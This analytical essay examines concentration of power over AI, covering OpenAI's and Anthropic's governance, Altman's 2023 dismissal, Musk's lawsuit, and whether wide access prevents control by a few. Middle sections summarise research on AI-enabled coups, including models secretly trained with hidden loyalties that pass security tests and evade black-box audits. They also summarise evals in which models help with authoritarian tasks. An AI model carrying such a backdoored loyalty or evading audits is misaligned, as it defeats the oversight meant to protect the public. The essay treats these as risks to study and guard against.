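A nonprofit has no owners to sue its directors, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Both could have challenged the 2025 restructuring, and they used this leverage to obtain continuing rights:

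- The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors.
- California's attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense.
- Senior company managers must be available to meet the California office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year.
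- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Neither state has a veto under these terms. An attorney general who disliked a proposal would have to either persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The foundation's board can also decide to give up the foundation's Class N shares, and with them its control.

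Still, the two elected officials had once stopped OpenAI's leaders from removing the main formal check on them, the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company first proposed a restructuring that would have ended that oversight, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It kept the nonprofit in charge after the attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, says the plan would have made the nonprofit a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety.

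Critics also thought the nonprofit had sold its claims on future profits too cheaply. OpenAI had capped investors' profits so that the nonprofit would receive whatever the company earned above the caps. The new structure removed the caps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. OpenAI points to a warrant that will give the nonprofit significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

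Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen raised a more basic objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had made one serious attempt to exercise control, in 2023.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. The directors gave the public almost no details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had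 removed him were leaving the board.

The formal checks on Altman failed almost completely. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him as chief executive, and he didn't have the shares to outvote them. He returned because the staff wanted to work for him, a partner was willing to pay them to do so elsewhere, and the company would have been nearly worthless without them.

The episode does not prove that the board was right. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. Directors who cannot explain a drastic decision should perhaps expect to lose the argument. Employees who can leave are also a check on whoever runs a company, and OpenAI's employees, who used that power to protect Altman in 2023,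 might later use it against him.

The crisis also started the effort to restructure OpenAI, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The conditions that Delaware and California later imposed clarified the directors' powers and duties. But a future board that dismissed a popular chief executive would face the same difficulty as the old one, because employees could still resign and investors would still want him back.

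### *Musk v. Altman* and the plan to go public

Musk asked a court to remove Altman, which the board had failed to do. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he asked the court to undo the reorganisation and remove both men from their positions. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion.

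After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury rejected Elon Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day. The jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his case. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, Fortune (2026) noted, so the verdict does not settle that accusation against Altman.

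Musk said he would appeal, and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". The Miami Herald reported that the judge thought he might struggle on appeal because when the deadline expired was a question of fact for the jury.

The verdict removed an obstacle to listing OpenAI on the stock market. On 8 June the company announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the American securities regulator. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put the company's value at $852 billion. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). A few weeks later Altman ruled out 2026, saying the safety problems facing the industry would make it "an ill-advised moment to go public".

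*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure" in the same interview. He said the company had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". This is a good argument for the foundation's control, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier plan to end that control.

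A listing would not by itself change who appoints the directors. As long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares, people who buy ordinary shares will own part of the company without choosing its board. They could still put pressure on the board, since a falling share price would hurt employees and make it harder to raise money for data centres.

### How large OpenAI is

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. When the company changes what ChatGPT will discuss or how it presents a contested subject, the change can reach all of them at once.

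But many users can switch to a competitor, and some have. An analyst quoted by O'Brien thought OpenAI was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, and Dina reported in August that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. OpenAI is therefore plausibly part of the small group Altman warned about, but it cannot control the world by itself. The advantage he feared most was having much more capable AI than everyone else, which is different from having a large audience.

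### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic's founders have more formal power than Altman does. The company filed to go public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares, two of which matter most for control.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the arrangement to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest" in Anthropic.

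The other is also a single share, which Anthropic's seven co-founders hold through a company of their own. This share gives them 50.1% of the votes in nearly every other shareholder decision, including the election of the remaining directors. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, the share's vote follows the public shareholders' votes.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, but this would not reduce their control. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. If they keep their pledges, they would own about 2% but still have 50.1% of the vote. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that members of the public who buy shares will never be able to outvote them.

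| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most of the directors | The foundation's board, which appoints all of them | The trust |
| Whether the chief executive has a say in that choice | Yes, Altman has one of eight votes | Amodei is not a trustee |
| What the founders or chief executive hold | Altman reportedly took no shares in 2025 | Seven founders control 50.1% of most other votes |
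| How the arrangement could end | The foundation gives up its Class N shares | The founders' special vote ends after fewer than three have remained in their company for 90 days; the trust's share has no expiry date |

In *Our structure*, OpenAI claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger on the most important point, who can dismiss the chief executive, because the people who choose most of its directors do not work for the company or sit on its board with him. OpenAI's looks better in that no founder has a permanent majority of shareholder votes and the two attorneys general have a formal right to know about major changes.

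Neither arrangement gives users a vote. Anthropic's trustees could also face the same problem as OpenAI's directors in 2023, who had the legal power to remove the chief executive but whose staff refused to accept the decision.

### The critics and OpenAI's answers

Some criticism of Altman concerns his character. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the New Yorker based on interviews with more than 100 people. Most of them described him as having an unrelenting drive for power, according to the magazine Mother Jones. An unnamed OpenAI board member said he combined a strong desire to be liked with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. Sue Yoon, a former board member, saw him as someone who could talk himself into believing his own changing sales pitches, rather than as a "Machiavellian villain".

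The number of interviews makes this hard to dismiss as one person's grudge. But they are still testimony about Altman's motives, some of it anonymous, and people who have fallen out with a chief executive may be more willing to talk about him. Mother Jones's parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has focused on a statement that outsiders can check. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate hearing, at which Marcus also testified, that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus later objected that Altman had an indirect stake through Y Combinator. OpenAI described this as a small investment that a Y Combinator fund made before Altman worked at OpenAI full time. The sum may have been trivial to Altman, but a fuller answer would have mentioned the stake.

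Karen Hao is less concerned with Altman's honesty. In the book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao compares OpenAI and its competitors to colonial empires, which take other people's resources, depend on cheap labour and justify both by promising progress. On this view, replacing Altman would change little, because the concentration of power comes from how the industry obtains its data, workers and computers.

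After the New Yorker article and an attack on his house, Altman wrote that it was important that "the democratic process remains more powerful than companies". Platformer, whose columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed but pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill on safety standards for frontier developers and had pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

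Lobbying is a legal part of democratic politics, as Platformer partly conceded, and a company can oppose a badly written law without opposing all law. But OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is strange for a company worried about unchecked power, because the bill would have reduced its accountability to the people its models harmed.

OpenAI's fullest answer is *Our principles*, which Altman published later that month. He promised to resist the use of AI "to consolidate power in the hands of the few", and wrote that key decisions should be made through democratic processes, not just by AI laboratories. He accepted that OpenAI deserved "an enormous amount of scrutiny". These are the right commitments, but he did not say which decisions he would hand over, to whom, or what would happen if OpenAI disagreed with the result.

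A version of Altman's warning was also part of OpenAI's case against Anthropic, its main competitor, three months before the *Relentless* interview. In an April memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story relied on fear and on the belief that "a small group of elites" should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a caricature.

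### Whether Altman is inconsistent, and whether he is wrong

Fearing concentrated power can be consistent with running a frontier company. Altman reasoned in 2015 that someone would build the technology anyway, so it mattered who did. But all his rivals can make the same argument. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk started his own AI company in 2023. Each new company added a competitor and also put another small group of people in charge of powerful AI.

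There is fairly good evidence that Altman is inconsistent and wants limits on other companies that he would not accept for his own. Under his leadership, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control and lobbied against outside rules, and in his 2022 email he hoped that an open release would make new competitors harder to fund. However, OpenAI accepted the attorneys general's conditions, and Altman has said he is open to mandatory testing. He seems to accept limits most readily when he has helped design them or has little choice.

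The warning could be true even if Altman is insincere, because whether a few people could use AI to control everyone else depends on what AI can do, who has it and what stops them. Much of the critics' evidence supports the warning. If a chief executive can survive dismissal by the board that legally controls the company, and seven people can keep a majority of votes with 2% of the shares, then small groups can hold power over frontier AI that others struggle to check. If Farrow and Marantz's sources are right about Altman's character, the danger he described is greater, because such a person already runs a frontier AI company.

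His inconsistency matters for the parts of his argument that require trust. Outsiders can check whether ChatGPT is cheap and widely available. They have much less evidence about what OpenAI would do with an overwhelming lead, so they depend on his word and on a board that has already lost one dispute with him.

In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, published in *The New Republic*, Aronoff (2026) argued that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. A rule requiring every frontier developer to accept outside inspection would bind OpenAI whether or not Altman was sincere, and would still bind it after he left.

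## Would wide access to AI prevent control by a few?

Altman's main remedy was wide access to AI rather than inspection. His case depends on three claims: that a small group could use AI to control everyone else, that wide access would stop them, and that giving up liberty for safety has always been a loss. Researchers have described plausible ways for a few people to take control. Wide access would make some of these harder but would not affect others. The claim about liberty is too broad to fit the historical record.

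### How a few people could take control

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and falls if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, examines what would happen if AI removed this dependence. The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, political strategy and other skills useful for seizing power.

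In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The designers train them to follow the law as well, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots will therefore obey an illegal order, including an order to carry out a coup. A few battalions of these robots could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with that many troops when other forces stayed out of the way.

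Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, has a similar worry about civil servants. In his Windows on Theory post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines AI tax inspectors who would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to pursue a government's opponents. He adds that laws meant to restrain governments were not written with AI in mind, and that legislatures and courts have adopted it more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

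A company chief could also take control without any open claim to obedience, by building systems with a hidden loyalty. Forethought describes roughly these steps:

1. The chief executive of a leading AI company replaces its researchers with AI systems that do as they are told.
2. The executive orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. No employee is left to notice.
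3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. The army buys the company's systems, or uses them to design its own. They pass its security tests because they behave well until they receive the signal.

The tampering may have happened several model generations before the army inspects anything. Researchers have already planted narrow loyalties in test models, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors can miss these loyalties if they have no access to a model's internals.

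AI companies have only partly taken the first step. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays of AI labour for every human workday in the company's research organisation in mid-August. But people still set the priorities and judged the results. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Because the companies still relied on their staff, a chief executive who tried this in 2026 would have had many potential witnesses.

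The remaining route is to have much better AI than anyone else. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage. An executive or senior official might then demand unmonitored access to the newest system. Forethought suggests that such a person could use it to hack an army's robots or have automated factories secretly build drones. A head of state could also use the system in ordinary politics, to win elections with targeted propaganda and find legal loopholes for dismantling the courts' powers.

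Nobody has a good estimate of how likely these scenarios are. The military ones require robots that can replace soldiers and a government careless enough to deploy them in large numbers. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI much more advanced than existed then. AI has since advanced very quickly in mathematics and hacking, which makes exclusive access the least far-fetched of the three. The political route also requires no robots. Altman's argument requires only that a few people could plausibly take control, and these points are enough to establish that.

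Forethought considered the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely to plot to seize control. Giving everyone ChatGPT would do little to stop a head of state or a general, because it would not change whom an army's robots obey.

### Would the models refuse to help?

Wide access would be safer if AI models refused to help people who wanted to dominate others. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether five leading models would refuse. Its 138 scenarios included building a mass surveillance system, spreading strategic disinformation and hiding a model's safety problems from inspectors. Hall disguised the requests to different degrees. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

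Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for a routine change to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious, all five models complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social-credit database, and Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Hall had not yet checked the AI judges against human ones, but these two examples are easy to recognise as help with authoritarian software, even without a score.

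*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on less dramatic requests, such as help winning a licence that a competitor holds. None of the requests about power specified a method, so a model could not object to one.

| Type of request | What happens to power | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains and nobody loses | 3.1% |
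| Disempowerment | Somebody else loses and the user gains nothing | 14.5% |
| Power grab | The user gains by taking power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| Control | Nobody's power changes, but the subject is sensitive, such as dark fiction | 20.3% |

The models refused more often when more people stood to lose, rejecting 13.8% of requests for help with power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society. They still gave some help with most of the latter. Within each type of request, Martorell and colleagues found no detectable effect of the user's existing power on refusals. When they pooled the three types that shift power, they found that the models refused dominant users only modestly more often.

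A low refusal rate is not always a fault, since taking a licence from a competitor is usually legitimate. The researchers also recorded only each model's first answer, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching it on reduced refusals further.

A business that builds a service on a model can change these results with a sentence or two of instructions. *AuAu* (2026) reports that a simple authoritarian instruction from such a business greatly increased models' authoritarian tendencies, and that only two of the 17 models tested were robust. A model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian it was.

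Training can improve refusals. Anthropic later used Hall's test to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, which did better on it, according to Hall's newsletter Free Systems. Hall welcomed this but wanted new, secret scenarios, because a model may do well on a published test only because it was trained on it. Hall also thought the head of an AI company could always get around a model's guardrails, so the limits on such people had to come from outside the model.

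Barak reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In Windows on Theory, he argues that a model working in a classified setting can't talk to a neighbour or read the news, so it often can't know whether its task is part of a power grab. He also doesn't want AI to decide for itself when to leak secrets or defy a government. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's moral judgment, but it hardly justifies leaving out refusals that work in obvious cases.

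### One subscriber and 10,000 agents

Even if everyone had the same model and it helped everyone equally, some people could still run far more copies of it.

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, or copies of a model working by themselves, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents took 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work in total. A subscriber running one agent day and night would need about 100 years to do the same amount.

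The agents may have duplicated some of one another's work, so a single agent might need less than a century. But the comparison understates the subscriber's disadvantage in another respect. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the model was not available to the public, and OpenAI described it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", the model it had just put on sale.

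The difference in money is just as large. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced 300 billion tokens of output, including their work on other problems. Willison calculated that an outsider would have paid $15 million for those tokens at Astra's public price, which would take 12,500 years to save at $100 a month.

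Cheaper AI would let an individual subscriber run more agents, but it wouldn't reduce OpenAI's relative advantage. If the price fell by 90%, the same spending would get the subscriber ten agents instead of one, and OpenAI 100,000 instead of 10,000. OpenAI would still have 10,000 times as many.

For many purposes, it hardly matters that some people have much more AI than others. A tenant who wants to understand a lease needs one competent assistant, and is no worse off because the landlord can afford a thousand. Altman's hope that AI will give people more ability to run their own lives is reasonable for tasks like this. But the gap can matter more in a contest, such as a court case. If the landlord's agents search every precedent and prepare for every argument the tenant might make, the tenant may do worse than when neither side had AI.

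Barak describes the same problem in terms of game theory, in which each player normally knows what moves are possible. A much more intelligent player can predict what the opponent will do and find moves the opponent doesn't know exist. He therefore lists unequal computing power as a way for a few people to gain political power over everyone else.

People can narrow the gap by pooling their resources. Ten thousand subscribers with one agent each could match the size of OpenAI's run, and a university, trade union or newspaper could rent thousands of agents for a few days. They would first have to agree on what to do, whereas a chief executive only has to give the order. They would also need a model as good as the one the company was using, which public access does not guarantee.

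### What the owner can still change

Subscribers to a closed model also depend on decisions its owner can make at any time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added safeguards that detect certain requests, including requests to help develop frontier language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that by 11 June the company had changed how those safeguards behaved. Under the revised safeguards, when a request in one of Anthropic's apps is detected, the older Opus model answers it and the app notifies the user. If the request comes from software that a developer has connected to Fable 5, Anthropic blocks it by default.

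Anthropic said it did not want to speed up rivals who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. So millions of people could use Fable 5, but not to create an alternative to Anthropic. The safety reason may be sincere, but the rule would also protect Anthropic's business.

Developers can also influence what users are able to argue. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help with influence campaigns based on real operations linked to authoritarian states. With one exception, the Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to help with factually grounded claims critical of China than with comparable harmless claims. If a billion people relied on such a model, its developer would have helped to shape their arguments, even if the service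 was free.

The most drastic power is to cut people off, as Anthropic did when it obeyed the June export order. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, so customers went without it for 19 days.

### Competition and open weights

The best argument that wide access limits power is that customers can leave an owner who abuses that power. Competition between laboratories also makes exclusive access less likely. If three companies have models of similar ability, each can look for weaknesses that the others might exploit, and no chief executive can count on a decisive lead.

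If all the closed laboratories adopt the same restriction, customers can still switch to open-weight models. These are only about four months behind closed models, so for most purposes customers would not lose much by switching.

This may not last. Forethought expects fewer companies to stay at the frontier, because training costs are rising and the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead. Governments might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. A four-month lag matters little while progress is slow, but could be decisive if a company made years of progress in that time.

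*All Watched Over* (Barak, Windows on Theory, 2026) compares AI with the personal computer. In the 1960s many left-wing activists hated computers as tools of big companies and the army. A group of Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap machines could set people free, and their movement led to the Apple II. So far AI has gone the other way, towards larger models in larger data centres, and Barak fears that concentrated power could be the "default path". He does not think it is inevitable, since voters and legislators can still choose how to distribute the technology. But the comparison counts against relying on abundant AI alone to prevent control by a few, because chatbot subscribers do not own the system they use, as Apple II buyers did.

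Competition also restrains only companies that need customers. A government with its own AI does not need them, and neither does a company that can earn more by using its best model itself than by selling access to it.

Wide access may even make some power grabs easier. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as hacking ability like that of Mythos spreads, fewer conspirators will be needed to disrupt a country's essential systems at a critical moment. Disrupting a government falls far short of replacing it, and defenders can use the same tools to repair those systems. But Altman's remedy does not address this danger, because it would also give AI to plotters who lack it today.

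Forethought recommends that everyone should ideally have access to AI for ordinary reasoning and strategic advice. If that would be too dangerous, many employees, auditors and both the executive and the legislature should still have it. Companies would withhold AI's most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, from the public, and several independent bodies would monitor their use. This would prevent a monopoly without giving every criminal the same tools. For the abilities most useful in a coup, protection would therefore depend on a limited number of institutions checking one another, not on universal access.

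### Is giving up liberty for safety always a loss?

Altman's claim about liberty makes it easier to reject such restrictions altogether. Barak wrote *All Watched Over* after a discussion with Altman, and it gives examples that the available accounts of the interview lack. In Windows on Theory, he points out that there were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and that the NSA was dealing with terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. He thinks the responses to these real threats still weren't worth the freedoms people lost.

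The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron examined this kind of trade in a 2003 essay, "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people said that the balance between liberty and security had to shift. Waldron objected that talk of balance makes it hard to see whose liberty is reduced. A government may reduce the liberty of a small minority, such as foreigners or Muslims, to make the majority feel safer, while the majority gives up none of its own.

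Waldron also asked for evidence that the loss of liberty would bring more safety, since frightened people may want their government to do something even if it doesn't work. Powers that protect citizens from terrorists can also make them less safe from their own government. These points apply to AI too. When a company restricts a model, it may protect everyone, but the excluded users bear the burden and the company keeps the power. Waldron's argument is about what a government has to show before it imposes a restriction, and he did not conclude that every restriction fails.

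Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, defended such trades in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that a government with sensible policies can't gain more security without giving up some liberty, and that the best balance between the two changes when a new threat appears. They thought the executive was better placed than judges to find that balance because it had more information and could act faster. They also argued that liberties usually recover after an emergency, and rejected the idea of a ratchet, in which emergency powers accumulate because governments never give them back.

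The NSA's collection of telephone records supports Altman. After 2001 the agency gathered records of Americans' calls in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. The public learned of this in 2013, when Snowden leaked the details. The next year an independent federal body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reported finding no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. People had lost privacy for little or no gain in safety. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, which fits Posner and Vermeule's view that liberties recover, though it did so only after more than a decade and Snowden's leak.

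Compulsory smallpox vaccination is evidence against Altman's position. In 1902, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated during an outbreak. A pastor named Henning Jacobson refused, was fined $5 and took his case to the Supreme Court, which upheld the law in 1905. The United States ended routine vaccination in 1972, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared that smallpox had been eradicated, which vaccination had made possible. Compulsion deserves only part of the credit, because many people chose to get vaccinated. Even so, a small restriction helped bring an enormous benefit, and it ended when the danger did.

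But in 1927 the Supreme Court cited its vaccination ruling to justify the forced sterilisation of a woman whom Virginia had labelled "feeble-minded". This supports a weaker version of Altman's claim, that powers granted for safety can outlast the danger and serve worse ends.

The vaccination order was public, there was good evidence that the vaccine worked, and Jacobson could challenge the law in court. Ordinary citizens could not contest the telephone programme because they did not know about it. These differences matter for AI restrictions, which Barak wants to be narrow and directed at specific, measurable risks. That is a better rule than rejecting all restrictions. A public ban on helping people make smallpox could easily satisfy it, but a secret list of approved customers would be much less likely to.

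### Safeguards that do not depend on wide access

Other protections, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties, would work even if only a few organisations had the best models. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's internals and training data, and ideally the code that trained it and the history of changes to that code. A loyalty that doesn't show in conversation may be easier to find in the training data. But auditors with this much access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model. They might also miss a loyalty if the company had much better AI than they did, because its AI could hide the loyalty too well for theirs to find.

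Security inside the company matters for the same reason. Forethought wants logs of how employees use AI, and protections that even senior executives can't bypass. These measures would slow research, and a chief executive would have to accept being treated as a possible threat.

Legal limits could address the military scenarios more directly than consumer access can. Forethought's proposals include a command structure in which no single person controls enough robots to stage a coup, and a requirement for armies to use AI from several independent suppliers. This would slow an army's decisions and complicate its equipment, and the army might have to use a second-best system alongside the best one. AI that follows the law would help too, but in a constitutional crisis the branches of government may disagree about what the law is, so a model's refusal to follow the president's orders would favor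 one side.

It also matters who writes such rules. Hall gives the argument that if private companies decide which government requests are authoritarian, they may overrule elected officials. Legislation would address this problem better than a company's own policy, but it would take longer to adopt, and a determined ruler with a majority could repeal it.

Barak puts more weight on oversight, arguing in Windows on Theory that courts, legislators and the press need strong AI of their own because people alone can't supervise a government that works at machine speed. An AI monitor could read every document in an archive, and the government could erase its memory afterwards, so it might safely see more classified material than any human inspector. But the monitor needs records to read, and keeping them reduces privacy. Barak would limit how long they are kept and bar people from reading them, but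 the public would then have to trust whoever configures the monitor.

Computing power is easier to supervise than software because it is housed in large, expensive buildings. Forethought wants companies to disclose how they use their computers, and more people to share decisions about AI development. A stricter rule would require several parties, such as the company, a regulator and an independent board, to approve any very large use of computing power. A chief executive then couldn't secretly put 10,000 agents to work on a political campaign, even with a model nobody else had. The parties would need to agree on what counts as very large, and any one of them could delay useful research or demand something in return for its consent.

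Forethought's researchers accept that a leader determined to seize power may try to remove these safeguards first. But they think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. They also argue that today's powerful people have a reason to support the safeguards, because none can be sure of being the one who ends up in control.

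Shared control can also make existing inequalities permanent. Barak warns that very intrusive checks on who is training AI could concentrate power, and that a pause in development might protect the leading companies by stopping others from catching up. He compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the advantage of countries that had tested nuclear weapons before it was signed. He thinks the treaty was worth that drawback, but that AI is different because it has so many peaceful uses.

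## How Altman's warning changed from 2024 to late 2026

Barak's concern about shared controls applies to Altman's own plan of 30 November 2026, in which he and Brockman asked the frontier laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In 2024 Altman had wanted America to build AI faster because he feared that authoritarian governments would get ahead. Over the next two years, AI companies replaced foreign governments as the main danger in his statements. From September 2026 he gave equal weight to the danger of AI escaping human control.

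| Date | Occasion | Who or what might take control | Altman's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Newspaper article | Authoritarian governments, especially China's and Russia's | An American-led coalition that stays ahead in AI |
| February 2025 | Blog post | Authoritarian governments watching their own people | More power for individuals |
| February 2026 | Speech in New Delhi | One company or country | Spreading AI widely, with international coordination |
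| April 2026 | Personal blog post | Anyone set on being the one to control AI | Sharing the technology and keeping democracy in charge |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's principles | "A small handful of companies" | Wide access and democratic decisions |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's plan | A few companies, governments or individuals | Wide access, plus an international body able to slow development |
| July 2026 | *Relentless* interview | A few people or companies | Abundant, cheap AI for everyone |
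| August 2026 | Interview with David Senra | A few companies or people, some of them trying to protect the world | Letting society steer AI |
| September 2026 | Post on X | AI itself, or one person, company or country | Safety work that stays ahead of AI's abilities, on a "narrow middle path" |
| October 2026 | Politico interview | One laboratory holding AI on everyone's behalf | Public access, at the price of some harm |
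| November 2026 | Proposal with Brockman | AI far beyond human understanding | Agreed limits that loosen as safeguards improve |

### Foreign governments

On 25 July 2024, exactly two years before the *Relentless* episode came out, Altman published an article in the Washington Post. He called control of AI the "urgent question of our time", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. His warning was about authoritarian states. He expected governments such as China's and Russia's to use AI to spy on their citizens and build cyberweapons, and to keep its benefits to themselves.

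Altman wanted better security at American laboratories, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports, and new international institutions to set standards. None of these proposals was meant to limit the power of American AI companies, and the new data centres would have increased it, since companies like OpenAI would use them.

In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, Altman turned to what governments do to their own people. He wanted to lean towards empowering individuals as AI grew more capable, because he thought the other likely path was authoritarian governments using it for mass surveillance. He also observed that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, which is the basis for his confidence that AI can be cheap.

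This remedy is close to the one he gave in July 2026, but it works poorly against a surveillance state. A government that can block foreign chatbots and read conversations on domestic ones may benefit from cheap AI more than its citizens do. In the same post, Altman also expected some safety limits to be unpopular, so he evidently thought at the time that a few were worth having.

### From governments to companies

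At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman extended his warning to include companies, saying that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin. He also suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate work on AI.

In his April blog post after the attack on his house, Altman said that AGI had a "ring of power" dynamic. In Tolkien's novels, the ring corrupts people who want to use it, including those who mean well. Altman compared this to the ambition to be the one who controls AGI, and proposed that nobody should have the ring. This version of the warning applies most naturally to OpenAI, because he was trying to explain the feuds among AI companies, including his own. It also resembles what Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Musk in 2017 about an "AGI dictatorship".

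Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman described the bad future as one in which "a small handful of companies" used and controlled superintelligence. He did not mention authoritarian governments. He admitted that OpenAI's spending on computing power could "look weird", but defended it as a way to make AI cheap enough for everyone.

Rivalry with Anthropic, which was restricting Mythos by April, probably made the change more pronounced. But Altman had already expressed his fear of companies in New Delhi, before Anthropic announced Mythos. He had held a version of that fear in 2015, when he wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first.

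Altman never entirely stopped warning about governments. On 8 June, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) opposed power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Seven weeks later, on *Relentless*, Altman gave a narrower list that left governments out.

### What Altman had already conceded by June

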